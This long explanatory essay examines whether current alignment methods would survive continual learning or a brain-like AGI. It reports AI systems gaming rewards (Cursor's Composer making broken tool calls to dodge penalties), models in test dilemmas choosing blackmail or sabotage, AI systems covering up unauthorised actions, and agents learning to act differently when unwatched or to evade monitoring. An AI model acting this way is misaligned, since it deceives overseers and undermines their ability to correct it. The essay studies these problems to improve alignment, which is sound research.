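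The method starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which makes the reward of a reply y equal to β ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)] + β ln Z. The method also assumes that a person prefers one reply to another with probability σ(d), where d is the difference between their rewards and σ(d) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). When one reward is subtracted from the other, the term with Z, which nobody can compute in practice, cancels out. For a preferred reply w and a rejected reply l, the loss to minimise is then

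L = −ln σ( β ln[π(w)/π_ref(w)] − β ln[π(l)/π_ref(l)] )

At the start of training, the model and the reference are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred reply and halves that of the rejected one, the expression in the outer brackets becomes 0.1 × ln 4, or about 0.14, and the loss falls to about 0.63. Some later variants leave out the reference model, but they still work by shifting probability between replies that the model can already write.

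A brain-like AGI has no such probabilities for developers to shift. The nearest equivalent would be to edit its value function directly, but the agent would keep learning afterwards. In the simplest case, each temporal-difference update corrects a fraction α of the error, which leaves 1 − α of any edit. With α at 0.1, less than 1% of the edit would remain after 44 updates. The edit would last longer if it stopped the agent from trying the behaviour at all, because the agent would then receive no reward that could correct it.

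Developers could still use the reward model by putting it in the reward function, where it would score the agent for as long as the agent ran. But a capable planner would then have years to exploit the reward model's mistakes, with no reference model to limit that behaviour. Human comparisons would still be useful as data for building a better reward model, but there would be no fine-tuning step.

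### Feedback from an AI with written principles

Anthropic introduced constitutional AI in 2022 to replace much of the human labelling. The model drafts a reply, criticises it using a written principle, and rewrites it. Developers fine-tune the model on the rewritten replies, then apply reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judges replies against the principles.

Constitutional AI needs a capable model from the start, because an untrained network could neither criticise a draft nor improve it. *Foom & Doom 2* therefore groups it with the methods that favour some of a model's pretrained patterns over others. Constitutional AI must also come last in training, and it needs a reference model if its reinforcement learning uses a KL penalty.

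The judge is easier to reuse than the training procedure. A separate language model could read a record of what a brain-like AGI had done, compare it with the principles and pass a score to the reward function. The agent would learn which actions the judge scores highly, and these would match the principles only as far as the judge could understand the actions. Understanding them gets harder as the agent keeps learning while the judge stays fixed. One commenter on the 2026 post hoped that continual learning would let an agent and its overseer develop together, so that the agent could not keep exploiting the same biases in the overseer. This might help, but neither system would then have a final version.

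### Character training

Character training tries to give a model a general disposition, such as honesty or care for the person it is talking to, instead of correcting its mistakes one at a time. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested how far such training carries over to situations it doesn't cover, using fictional dilemmas that tempt a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model, took the harmful action 22% of the time on average.

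The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted very similar temptations, but the rate fell only to 15%. They then generated new answers with an extra instruction that encouraged the assistant to think about its ethics, and removed the instruction before training. The assistant still resisted every temptation in these answers, but now it usually explained why. Training on them brought the rate down to about 3%, and using roughly three times as much data brought it down to about 1%.

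A third dataset did as well with only 3 million tokens, 28 times less text. In it, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. The model trained on it also did best on a broader automated test of misaligned behaviour, where training on the temptations themselves had helped less. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. The model misbehaved 19% of the time when the dataset was made without a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

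Advising a person and acting alone with access to a company's email are different tasks, so this is good evidence that alignment training can generalise. Kutasov and colleagues think the original misbehaviour came from a gap in the training: nearly all of Claude 4's safety examples were ordinary chats, so when the model was placed in a dramatic story about an AI with tools, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about AIs in such stories. In one of the tests, it behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. If they are right, character training works largely by making the model act more consistently as a good character that it can already play.

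Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), from the same company, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This fits the weak result from training on the temptations themselves, but it is a reason not to treat the success of the advice data as typical. Those experiments also used older models and a limited set of tests. By December, Anthropic was investigating real incidents, some of which involved AI systems trying to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

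Character training doesn't have to use a reference model, so it looks like the easiest fine-tuning method to repeat. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes a hypothetical language model that receives a little character training every day before it returns to work. This training would still depend on the model having a suitable character to return to, and a brain-like AGI would have only the character that its rewards had formed.

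### Documents about good conduct

Developers can also train a model on descriptions of good conduct rather than sample conversations. They have a language model write essays, articles and stories, then train on these as they would on pretraining text. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and fiction about AIs that behave admirably, then gave it generic chat training. In one experiment, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

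Many of the stories described an AI getting through an ordinary difficult conversation and narrated how it set boundaries or kept calm. None were about blackmail. Adding about 12,000 of them to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know whether the psychological detail was necessary or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked.

The experimental models that remembered more of the constitution's content also tended to blackmail less, which suggests that they had not merely learned to recite it. But they had not fully adopted what they knew. Models gave different answers when the researchers asked what Claude thinks than when they asked "what do you think", and even the later Claude Opus 4.5 did this.

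The improvement also lasted through reinforcement learning, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to instill values early. But the researchers chose reinforcement-learning tasks that trained the model to be harmless. They don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat when the tasks encourage it. An agent that learns while it works could encounter many such tasks.

### What a brain-like AGI would learn from the same documents

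Reading the constitution and the stories would change a brain-like AGI's wants no more than watching people does. It would know that people value honesty and that its developers want it to accept being shut down, and it could predict what a kind and composed AI would say in a hard conversation. In the terms of *Foom & Doom 2*, all of this knowledge counts as "is" rather than "ought".

Understanding other minds doesn't change this. Byrnes points out that hunters think about what an animal wants and feels while preparing to kill it. A detailed account of human values could likewise help an agent serve people or deceive them. He also mentions psychologists who tried to teach psychopaths to care about others and only made them better at faking empathy.

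People do pick up values from books, though, which Byrnes attributes to innate social drives. Most people want to fit in and follow norms, so learning that others admire honesty gives them some motivation to be honest. Documents about what people admire could influence a brain-like AGI in the same way if its reward function gave it similar drives. Developers could instead reward the agent while it read about honesty, but it might end up liking honesty, reading, or whatever else it was thinking about when the reward came.

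The recall test makes this disagreement partly testable. In language models, better recall of the constitution was associated with better behavior. Byrnes's account predicts that a from-scratch learner without social drives would recall the constitution very well but behave no better, except where good behavior benefited it.

### Filtering and unlearning

Developers can filter out documents about a dangerous subject, such as biological weapons, before pretraining begins, so that the model never learns it. Filtering needs no reference model and no stock of good behaviours. According to *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, O'Brien and colleagues showed in 2025 that it is the strongest current defence against people who fine-tune a model to make it dangerous.

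The protection lasts only while the model has no good way to learn the missing material. A model with frozen weights can learn only a limited amount from a forbidden manual in its context window, but a continual learner can study the manual, keep what it learns and go on to the next one. Its developer could add a second filter that blocks learning from dangerous material during use. However, an attacker could feed the model one innocent-looking piece at a time, perhaps over months, whereas today's fine-tuning services see a customer's whole dataset at once. The post compares the remaining protection to that of a model with public weights, which anyone can retrain.

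Developers may also want to withhold information about how to escape monitoring. An agent that learned during use could learn that too, including details of the newest safeguards if it had access to them. If the agent stored its memories as text, a filter could inspect what it had kept, but a brain-like AGI would have no such text to inspect.

The AI might not even need to find the missing documents. Byrnes expects this kind of AI to be able to build whole new fields of knowledge, so it could presumably work out much of a deleted subject from related chemistry and biology. Its world model also learns from failed predictions, so it can learn a lot where its knowledge has gaps.

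Filtering can also shape how a model behaves. With fewer stories about treacherous AIs in its training text, a language model has fewer such characters to imitate, and according to the post, this early influence may remain useful under continual learning. Filtering would only leave a brain-like AGI knowing less about treachery at first, and it could discover the advantages of lying the first time a lie worked.

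Unlearning is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model that already has it. Typically, developers train the model to do badly on a chosen set of texts while preserving its other abilities, which some methods check against a frozen copy. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined public models that had gone through unlearning of cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. If that is generally true, a continual learner might regain the knowledge without studying the subject again, because ordinary updates could disturb whatever was hiding it.

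Another approach is to let the model learn dangerous knowledge but confine it to particular modules during pretraining, so that developers can switch it on or off. Anthropic has published work on this. In a system that kept learning, the method would work only if new knowledge of the dangerous subject went into the same modules. A brain-like AGI that worked out some weapons chemistry from ordinary chemistry might store it in other modules.

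### System prompts

A system prompt is text that a developer places before a conversation to tell the model how to behave. It doesn't change the model's weights, and the developer can supply it again for every conversation. It is therefore the only method here that doesn't need to be the last change to the model, although the fine-tuning that taught the model to follow such instructions does need to come last.

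*Foom & Doom 2* counts prompting as another way of favouring patterns from pretraining. A model that has read many examples of polite, careful experts can act like one when the prompt describes such a person. A brain-like AGI would instead treat the prompt as an observation and learn from it what the developer wanted, much as a new employee learns from a staff handbook. The employee has a salary and usually some wish to get on with colleagues as reasons to comply, but the agent's reason would have to come from its reward function.

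The same request could still be very useful to an agent that already wanted to help. Developers would not have to write every task into the reward function, since the agent could read what they wanted and do it. The table lists what each method needs and what would be left of it in a brain-like AGI that learns from scratch and has no built-in social drives.

| Method | Stock of human-like behaviours | Fixed reference model | Last change | Takes on values from text | What would survive |
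|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Yes | Usually | Yes | No | The reward model, as part of the reward function |
| Direct preference optimisation | Yes | Yes, except in some variants | Yes | No | The comparisons, as data for a reward model |
| AI feedback against written principles | Yes | Usually | Yes | Partly | The AI judge, as a source of reward |
| Character training | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Knowledge of the wanted character |
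| Documents about good conduct | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Knowledge of what people value |
| Filtering of pretraining data | No | No | Yes | Only when used to shape conduct | A delay before the agent learns the material |
| Unlearning | No | In some methods | Yes | No | A temporary gap in knowledge |
| System prompts | Yes | No | No | No | Information about what the developer wants |

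## The case for repeating alignment training throughout the system's life

Most fine-tuning methods have to be the last change made to a model, which is impossible if the system keeps learning. One response is to repeat the alignment training as the system learns. This best suits a learner that develops from a language model, because it would start with a pretrained character that each round of training could restore.

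Seth Herd, an AI safety researcher who spent 23 years in a laboratory that built neural network models of the brain, estimates a 50% to 90% chance that the first AI able to take control from people will be a language model with added human-like faculties, such as lasting memory and better control of its own planning. He also finds it plausible that Byrnes's kind of AI will overtake language models. In *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025), Herd points out that people who can't form new memories are hard to employ in knowledge work, so companies have a strong reason to build agents that learn on the job. As these agents pick up beliefs and habits, their alignment may change too. He expects current alignment methods to remain useful for the language model at the centre of such an agent, but thinks they won't be enough to align the whole agent.

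### What each pass would have to correct

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes three ways an agent's values could change after release. The developer no longer chooses what the agent learns from, and so loses control over the general lessons it draws. The agent may also reflect on its goals and revise them, for instance when an instruction conflicts with its wish to reduce suffering. And agents that share a memory bank may pick up goals from one another.

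Repeating alignment training would help most with forgetting. It might do less for an agent that had reasoned its way to a new principle, because the agent could reinterpret the old training examples to fit that principle. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* (Subramani and Arike, 2026), the series that includes that post, suggests two ways to study this directly. Researchers could give a model goals that apply in different situations, put it in a situation where the goals conflict, and see which one it favours after reflection. They could also ask a model to revise its own constitution repeatedly and see which constitutions it eventually stops changing.

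### A loss function for repeated passes

The target of alignment can change as well as the model. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of continual learning in language models, note that a single pass on a fixed set of preferences has no way to take in new regulations, changing norms or newly discovered failures. They summarise repeated alignment in one loss function:

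L = L_pref(θ) + λ R(π_θ, π_old) − γ M_old

Here θ stands for the model's weights and π_θ for its current behaviour. The terms are:

- L_pref is the loss on the newest preferences. It could be the loss from direct preference optimisation, and it falls as the model comes to favour the replies that people now prefer.
- R is the retention term. It grows as the model moves away from π_old, its behaviour after earlier passes, and λ sets how much that matters.
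- M_old stands for the use of stored records of earlier preferences. It has a minus sign because keeping to those records should lower the loss, and γ sets its weight. This term is optional.

Suppose one possible update reduces the preference loss to 0.40 with a retention penalty of 0.5, and a second, more conservative update reduces it only to 0.55 with a penalty of 0.1. Ignoring the memory term, the totals are 0.45 and 0.56 if λ is 0.1, so training favours the first update. If λ is 1, the totals are 0.90 and 0.65, so training favours the second. The developer has to choose λ without knowing which old lessons will matter.

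The retention term works like the KL penalty in ordinary feedback training, except that the reference model can change. If developers always compare the model with its latest version, many small permitted changes can add up to a large one, but if the reference is always the first version, the penalty eventually interferes with useful learning. Among the methods in the survey, COPR takes its targets from the best policies of earlier stages, and LifeAlign consolidates records of past preferences into a longer-term memory.

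In their survey, Chen and colleagues distinguish forgetting an old norm from a conflict between an old norm and a new one. Most current methods deal only with forgetting. A retention term can make a model keep both norms, but it doesn't determine which should take priority. Chen and colleagues suggest putting safety rules in frozen layers and updating helpfulness in small added modules. That would settle some conflicts in advance, provided the frozen layers still worked properly as the rest of the model changed.

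### Keeping the passes from damaging ability

Safety training often makes a model slightly worse at other things. This loss may be acceptable once, but it could add up over hundreds of rounds of training. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, 2026) try to prevent the loss with orthogonal gradient projection.

A gradient is a list of numbers that shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. The method computes gradients on small samples of general tasks, which show the directions in which a change would affect general ability. Before each safety update, it removes the part of the safety gradient that lies along those directions:

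g_new = g − U(Uᵀg)

Here g is the safety gradient, and the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the protected directions. In a model with two weights, if the safety gradient is (3, 4) and the protected direction is (1, 0), the method removes the 3 and updates along (0, 4). A small enough step barely changes the loss on the general tasks.

The researchers tested this on two open models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, using 10,000 safety examples. They protected one direction for helpfulness and one for truthfulness, and in their preference-training tests they estimated each from 200 or fewer examples. The smaller model, Qwen2.5, went through supervised fine-tuning and then preference training. Without projection, its score on StrongReject, a test of refusing harmful requests, rose from 45 to 96, but its score on following precise instructions fell from 64 to 52. With projection,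 it scored 97 on StrongReject and 64 on following instructions.

The other model, Llama 3.1, lost some safety in exchange. With projection, it scored 94 instead of almost 100 on StrongReject, and 46 instead of 59 on WildChat, another safety test. In one comparison, training with projection took just under three hours, while plain fine-tuning took just under two and mixing in general data took over four.

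The directions also go out of date. Qwen2.5 scored 1.5% on a test of short factual questions when the researchers never recomputed the directions during preference training, and 3.4% when they recomputed them every five steps. A system that learned for years would need new reference examples as well as new gradients, because its important abilities would change.

This method protects general ability during safety training, so it could reduce how much ability the system loses over repeated passes. It doesn't protect alignment from what the system learns between passes. Developers could try the reverse by removing the part of each work-related update that would affect safety, but Sun and colleagues did not test that.

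### Choosing what the system learns between passes

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, address the learning that happens between passes of alignment training. They suspected that the examples with the largest gradients cause most of the damage to safety training, because their target answers differ most from what the aligned model would write. Many of these examples are harmless questions with very short answers, while the model usually writes long ones.

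Their method first drops examples with an unusually high or low loss, which leaves about 68% of each batch. It then measures the size of the gradient for each remaining example and trains only on those closest to the median, which make up a fifth of the original batch. The researchers fine-tuned three models on four tasks in a row: general instructions, school mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. After each task, they measured how often the models complied with harmful requests from a standard test. The table gives the average over the four stages.

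| Training method | Qwen2.5, 7B | Llama 3.1, 8B | Qwen3, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| Random selection of examples | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| KL penalty against the aligned model | 33.5% | 43.6% | 17.8% |
| Selection of moderate gradients | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |

Performance on the tasks stayed about the same or improved. Selection by gradient helped far more than random selection, but random selection also helped, so some of the benefit may come from training on less data. The models were still less safe than at the start, when Bach and colleagues measured success rates of about 2% for Qwen2.5 and 3% for Llama 3.1. The method slows the loss of safety training, but the model would still need another pass eventually.

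The KL penalty barely helped, which is a problem for the loss function above because a KL penalty is the most obvious choice for the retention term. The penalty may have been too weak, but limiting the overall change in behaviour doesn't seem to be enough.

Selecting training examples by gradient size would be harder with a brain-like AGI. Large gradients come from the examples that surprise the system most, and a system meant to work out new ideas needs to learn from surprises. If developers filtered out these examples, they might keep the system's values stable mainly by making it a worse learner.

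### Limits on updates, and memories people can read

Developers could also restrict the kinds of updates the system can make. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* distinguishes bounded from unbounded updates, and legible from inscrutable ones. Limiting an agent to adding notes to a file keeps its updates bounded and legible, safeguards that are lost if it can make any change to its own weights.

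One proposal in the series is to keep the last version from before release as a check on the version that has been learning. The learning version writes the answer, but the older version takes over if the word choices diverge too far in total from what it would have written. In another proposal, the learning version writes only brief advice, and the older version does the task. Both would limit the influence of new learning, but also how much the agent could benefit from it. In the second proposal, the older version also might not be able to interpret advice that relied on new concepts.

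Subramani and Arike would prefer agents to store as much as possible in ordinary text. They point to prompt optimisation, in which a second model reviews an agent's attempts and their rewards, then rewrites the agent's instructions. Anyone can then read the lessons. Biddulph and Carroll, who introduced this method in 2026, acknowledge that one prompt may not hold every useful strategy and that the method doesn't match ordinary reinforcement learning. The series suggests using it for the updates that matter most for safety and training the weights for the rest.

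Companies also have a commercial reason to keep using text memory. Once they have built tools for sharing and debugging notes, switching to memories that nobody can read would be expensive. That might keep agents' memories readable for some time, unless changing the weights turned out to be much more useful.

### Cursor updates a model every few hours

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, already updates its released programming model, Composer, using data from its customers. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. The company collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns the users' responses into rewards, and adjusts all the model's weights. It then runs a set of tests and releases the new version if nothing has become much worse. The cycle takes about five hours. For an earlier model that suggested code as people typed,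 Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect data for the next step.

In a comparison of versions of Composer 1.5, the updates made the model's edits 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code and dissatisfied replies 3.13% less common. The gains are small, but the company can repeat the process several times a day. Each cycle repeats only a small part of post-training, and a short alignment pass might well fit into each one.

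Composer also learned to exploit its rewards. Cursor at first discarded any example in which the model used a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to make a broken tool call when it was likely to fail a task, which let it avoid the penalty. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

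Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in real use, because customers complain when their code doesn't work. This is reasonable for broken code, but less reassuring for conduct that customers like or can't detect, such as flattery or a well-hidden shortcut. Rewards based on customers' reactions could make such conduct more common.

Cursor shows that frequent updates are practical, but it repeats training for usefulness, not training in values. It also keeps its versions separate, so its staff can test each one before release. They couldn't do that with an agent that learned during every task. Composer also doesn't learn from scratch. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Composer 2.5 builds on Kimi K2.5, an existing model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

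### Byrnes's first objection: imitation doesn't teach a frozen model to keep learning

Byrnes doubts that a language model could become the open-ended learner this plan assumes. He imagines training a transformer to predict each move of a deep Q-network, an early reinforcement learner, as that network improves at the Atari game *Breakout* over a million rounds of its own training. The developers then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play. Byrnes predicts that, unlike the deep Q-network, the transformer would not keep improving over the next 10 million moves.

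The deep Q-network improves by changing its weights millions of times. The frozen transformer would have to reproduce the effects of all those changes in its activations. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could search every possible program and would eventually find the deep Q-network's own learning algorithm, but training a transformer searches only through what a transformer can compute with fixed weights. Byrnes accepts that a frozen transformer might imitate a few steps of learning, or what a person learns in a minute, but not that it could imitate years of building one idea on another.

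Several people disagreed. The critic who had defended written notes in the linear algebra argument added that each new token carries information from the network's last layer back to its first, so a long series of notes allows far more steps of reasoning than a single pass. Reinforcement learning might also teach a model to notice when an explanation isn't helping and write a better one. Byrnes still thought the model would have to make sense of all the notes within one pass.

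Another critic cited an experiment in which a network imitated a reinforcement learner's training history and then seemed to improve on its teacher. Byrnes replied that the network had probably seen later episodes, in which the teacher was already playing well. He compared it to watching a friend take an hour to beat a video game boss and then doing it yourself in five minutes, because you have learned how to beat the boss but not how to learn. The critic admitted they had misread the graph. As a better test, Byrnes suggested stopping the recording before the teacher reaches its best and seeing whether the imitator still gets there.

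A third commenter had a small positive result. They trained a recurrent network, which carries information forward from step to step, to imitate a standard method of choosing between slot machines. Although the training used runs of 50 steps, the network kept learning successfully up to step 100. But the method only has to track how well each machine has paid, which is much simpler than learning a new science.

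Byrnes supported his case in early 2026 with observations about the models of the time, and later results weaken some of them. He said that models tend to fail on projects that have many interlocking parts and are unlike anything on the internet. But Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196*, is a long piece of connected reasoning that Claude could not have copied from its training text. This is evidence against a general inability to handle new and complicated projects. It doesn't show that Claude understood the whole proof at once, because a proof checker can confirm each part separately, and a proof differs from the private codebases that Byrnes gave as his example.

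Byrnes also cited mathematicians' impression that language models had not come up with useful new conceptual frames. The same proof makes that impression weaker evidence of a permanent limit but doesn't refute it, because a proof can combine known ideas in a new way. His prediction about a century of isolated research remains untested. When a commenter pointed to a system that had improved at mathematics by learning from machine-checked proofs, Byrnes replied that people had done mathematics for a long time without a proof checker, and otherwise left the question open.

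Language models trained only on old text, such as Talkie, might allow a fairer test. Researchers could give one model modern discoveries in a very long context, train another on the same material, and compare what each could do with it. According to the series on continual learning, the trained model would probably come up with useful ideas much more easily.

Given that expectation, the case for repeated alignment training depends little on this dispute. Subramani and Arike also think some kinds of learning will probably require changing the weights. If Byrnes is right about frozen models, developers will need to update the weights, and they can include alignment training when they do.

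### Byrnes's second objection: later learning would dilute the character

Byrnes's other objection applies even if developers keep updating the weights. As a system learns new fields, its own discoveries make up more and more of its training data, eventually almost all of it. Training then requires some way to judge which discoveries are correct or useful. Byrnes thinks this amounts to an objective function, and that enough training on it would replace the niceness from pretraining with ruthless pursuit of that objective.

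One commenter replied that developers can keep adding character training, so that its share of training never falls to zero. The commenter also argued that people interpret new experiences in light of the values they already have, which often strengthens those values. An AI might do the same, checking what it learns against its character before accepting it. People also learn a great deal from surprise, which seems to involve neither copying others nor ruthlessly pursuing a goal.

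A simple calculation shows what the first reply can achieve. Let x be 0 when the system behaves as its developers want, and 1 when it behaves exactly as its work rewards. Suppose each period of work closes a fraction a of the remaining distance to 1, and each alignment pass then removes a fraction b of x. After many rounds, the value of x just before each pass settles at

x = a / (a + b − ab)

If a is 0.1 and there are no passes, x approaches 1 however good the original training was. If each pass removes half the drift, x never rises above about 0.18, but if each removes only 5%, x rises to about 0.69. Repeated passes can therefore limit dilution, as long as they stay strong compared with the learning between them.

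The passes could easily get weaker. A pass written in today's concepts may barely cover a field that the system invented last month, and developers can correct only the misconduct they recognise. The system may also learn to behave well in the kind of situation it meets during a pass and follow its work rewards everywhere else. This is a serious concern because Anthropic has observed that character training often changes behaviour only in narrow contexts. Byrnes hasn't shown that b must fall towards zero, but nobody has shown that developers could keep it high through years of open-ended learning. Researchers have directly measured how much safety training survives ordinary fine-tuning, which is a separate question.

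### What snapshots offer a brain-like AGI

Developers of a brain-like AGI could still use snapshots, even though it would have no pretrained character to restore. Before making a thousand copies of a trained system, they could give it a long alignment pass, test it and save a snapshot. They could put far more work into that one pass than they could into aligning each copy separately.

An alignment training pass would have to work through reward. Developers might reward the system for being honest in situations that called for it, and continue until its value function favoured honesty in new situations too. Each copy would start with those values and then keep learning in its own job. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* notes that evaluators currently test a fixed snapshot, so their results would become less accurate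 as the copies learned.

The developers could retire each copy after a month and replace it with a fresh one from the snapshot. This would limit how far any copy could drift, but the company would lose everything the copy had learned, and learning on the job is much of the reason for building such a system. Copies could leave notes for their replacements, though if Byrnes is right about notes, a replacement would need time to learn any new concepts in them. The company could instead give its most experienced copy another pass of alignment training and make that the new snapshot. This would be much like repeating alignment training on a language model, except that each pass would start from whatever values the copy had learned from its rewards at work.

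The same reward function would keep training the copies after every pass of alignment training. If it rewarded honesty only while the developers were watching, the value function would gradually learn the difference between being watched and unwatched, and the next pass would have to undo that learning. The effects of each pass could last only if the rewards the copies received while working supported the same values, so the developers would need to get much of the reward function right before making the first copy.

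## The case for getting the reward function right before learning starts

Byrnes thinks designing such a reward function should become its own research field. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), he asks other researchers to join him and suggests that most people think too narrowly about what a reward function can look like. He has no working design himself. He hopes that when developers find that the obvious reward functions have stopped working, they can turn to a literature with better ones.

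### What the code can refer to on the first day

Unless developers delay the reward, this code has to run from the first day, when the agent has no concept of a person, honesty or harm. Suppose a programmer writes:

```
def reward(sensors, world_model):
    total = 0
    if sensors.battery_charge < 0.10:
        total = total - 1
    if world_model[HONESTY].is_active:
        total = total + 1
    return total
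```

The battery line works immediately because the charge is a sensor reading whose meaning the programmer knows. The honesty line can't work, because HONESTY is supposed to be the address of a concept in the agent's world model, which contains only noise on the first day.

After a year of learning, the agent may well have a concept of honesty, but the programmer still won't know where in its world model to find it. Byrnes's *Neuroscience of human social instincts* describes a learned world model as a huge number of unlabelled entries like "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823 with confidence 0.184". Honesty might be spread over thousands of these, and a second training run from different random weights would put it somewhere else. Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem.

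Unlike evolution, developers can use a language model as the judge, since it already has a concept of honesty. But it would judge only what the agent said and did, so a reward for honesty would really be a reward for whatever looks honest to this judge. Byrnes thinks that difference would be disastrous. He looks instead to the brain, because the same problem arises for the human genome and most people still end up caring about somebody. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, part of his introductory series, proposes working out how the brain does it.

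### How newborns find faces

Babies have to learn what their parents look like, because the genome can't contain a picture of any particular parent. In *CONSPEC and CONLERN* (1991), the psychologists John Morton and Mark Johnson proposed an explanation of how this learning starts, to reconcile two sets of results. Newborns turn their heads and eyes further to follow a simple moving drawing of a face than one with the features scrambled. But in tests with stationary pictures, babies showed no preference for faces until about two months, roughly when the early tracking response fades.

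Morton and Johnson's explanation has two parts, which work in sequence:

1. At birth, a circuit they called CONSPEC, probably below the cortex, holds a crude plan of a face, with blobs where the eyes and mouth should be.
2. When something that fits the plan moves across the baby's view, the baby turns to follow it.
3. The baby therefore spends a lot of time looking at faces, especially those of the people who care for it.
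4. A learning system, CONLERN, picks up the details of these faces. By about two months it guides where the baby looks.

The genome only has to supply a detector that is right often enough to give the learning system good examples. The detector may be cruder than a face template. Turati, Simion and colleagues (2002) found in *Newborns' Preference for Faces* that newborns also prefer non-face patterns with more elements in the top half. A detector for top-heavy patterns would still be accurate enough, since most such patterns that appear over a cot are faces.

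According to *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly cites this work as evidence that the cortex learns from scratch. The work is good evidence that a simple innate detector can guide much richer learning, but it concerns where babies look, and a baby can look at someone without caring how they feel.

### From a detector to a social drive

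Byrnes adds a learned predictor to the innate detector. His simplest example is fear of spiders. When the brainstem detects something small that skitters, it sets off a jolt of arousal. A predictor, probably in or near the amygdala, takes the person's current thoughts as input and learns to predict the jolt. It soon responds to the word "spider" or to a certain corner of the basement, and its output can set off the jolt without any spider in view.

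The predictor must not learn from the wrong thought. If you are daydreaming about a singer when a spider appears, you could end up afraid of the singer. Byrnes thinks the brainstem prevents this by forcing attention onto the spider, which drives out the daydream before the predictor updates.

He proposes that social drives begin in the same way. Innate detectors for faces, voices, touch and gait switch on a signal he calls "thinking of a conspecific" (a member of the same species). A predictor learns which thoughts go with this signal, so the thought of an absent friend can also switch it on.

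The next step, finding out how the other person feels, is the most original part of the hypothesis. Your brain has a predictor that learned from your own feelings to recognise displeasure. Byrnes suggests that when you notice your boss, the conspecific signal briefly cuts off attention to your own body. If the idea of distress is active in your cortex at that moment, it is probably about her, but the predictor still responds to it. The steering part of the brain now has a signal that means roughly "this person seems unhappy", even though it contains no knowledge of her job.

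Two more quantities determine what this does to you. One says how far you regard the person as a friend or an enemy, and the other is your arousal, which reflects how much is at stake. In a simplified form, while the conspecific signal is on:

social reward = friendliness × arousal × apparent pleasure

If a friend (+1) seems quite unhappy (−0.8) and arousal is 0.5, the reward is −0.4, which gives you a reason to help. If the person is an enemy (−1), the same unhappiness gives +0.4. Byrnes therefore calls this the compassion/spite circuit. He thinks it also explains why people want others to like them. The detectors respond most strongly when someone makes eye contact or calls out to you, which is when that person is thinking about you, so you learn to value their feeling good about you in particular.

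Byrnes is confident about the detectors and predictors, less so about how people read others' feelings, and he calls the specific social circuits speculative and oversimplified at best. The May 2026 version of his paper, *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, still has "a sketch" in its subtitle. The animal evidence is thin. Bartal and colleagues found in 2014 that rats free other rats from restraints only if they feel friendly towards them, but Byrnes accepts that a simpler mechanism could explain this, such as rats finding a happy squeak rewarding. He suggests finding the brainstem's face detector, tracing its outgoing connections and studying each target in turn.

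### Rewards that depend on thoughts

Byrnes thinks that human social drives, including compassion of this kind, depend on what a person is thinking about. Most reward functions that engineers build are instead what he calls "behaviourist", meaning that they depend only on the agent's visible conduct and the state of the world. Game scores are behaviourist, and so are reward models that grade a chatbot's replies. Curiosity rewards are an exception because they depend on what the agent already knows or expects.

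*Reward Function Design* (2025), a collection of working ideas, uses a thought experiment to show how a behaviourist reward function differs from a person's. An all-powerful being offers to buy your spouse a bubble tea if you press a button that vaporises a planet of happy aliens, too far away for anyone on Earth ever to know. You refuse, even though nobody could punish you, because you would know what you had done and thinking about it would feel bad. An agent with a behaviourist reward function would feel nothing, because its reward function can't register anything so far away.

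This raises a difficulty, because a learned reaction should fade if nothing ever confirms it. You close your eyes, the spider disappears from view, and the predictor should learn that spiders are harmless when you can't see them. Byrnes's answer is that the predictor learns only in certain conditions. Its update can be written as

p ← p + α g (y − p)

where p is the predictor's output, y is the signal from the innate detectors, α is the learning rate, and g is 1 when a person is present and 0 otherwise. Suppose the thought of a suffering friend gives p = 0.9, and α is 0.1. If g were always 1, each thought about the friend while she was away would come with y = 0, and p would fall below 0.1 after 21 such thoughts. With g at 0 in her absence, p stays at 0.9. The predictor keeps producing a real reward signal from thoughts alone, so people don't gradually learn to betray friends who are out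 of sight.

Pride may work in a similar way. Byrnes thinks people get a small reward whenever they imagine how a friend or idol would see them, perhaps thousands of times a day. Wanting to impress a friend tomorrow can lead to planning and deception, but feeling proud of what you are doing now gives you less reason to scheme because the reward comes from the act itself.

### Whether punishment teaches an agent not to get caught

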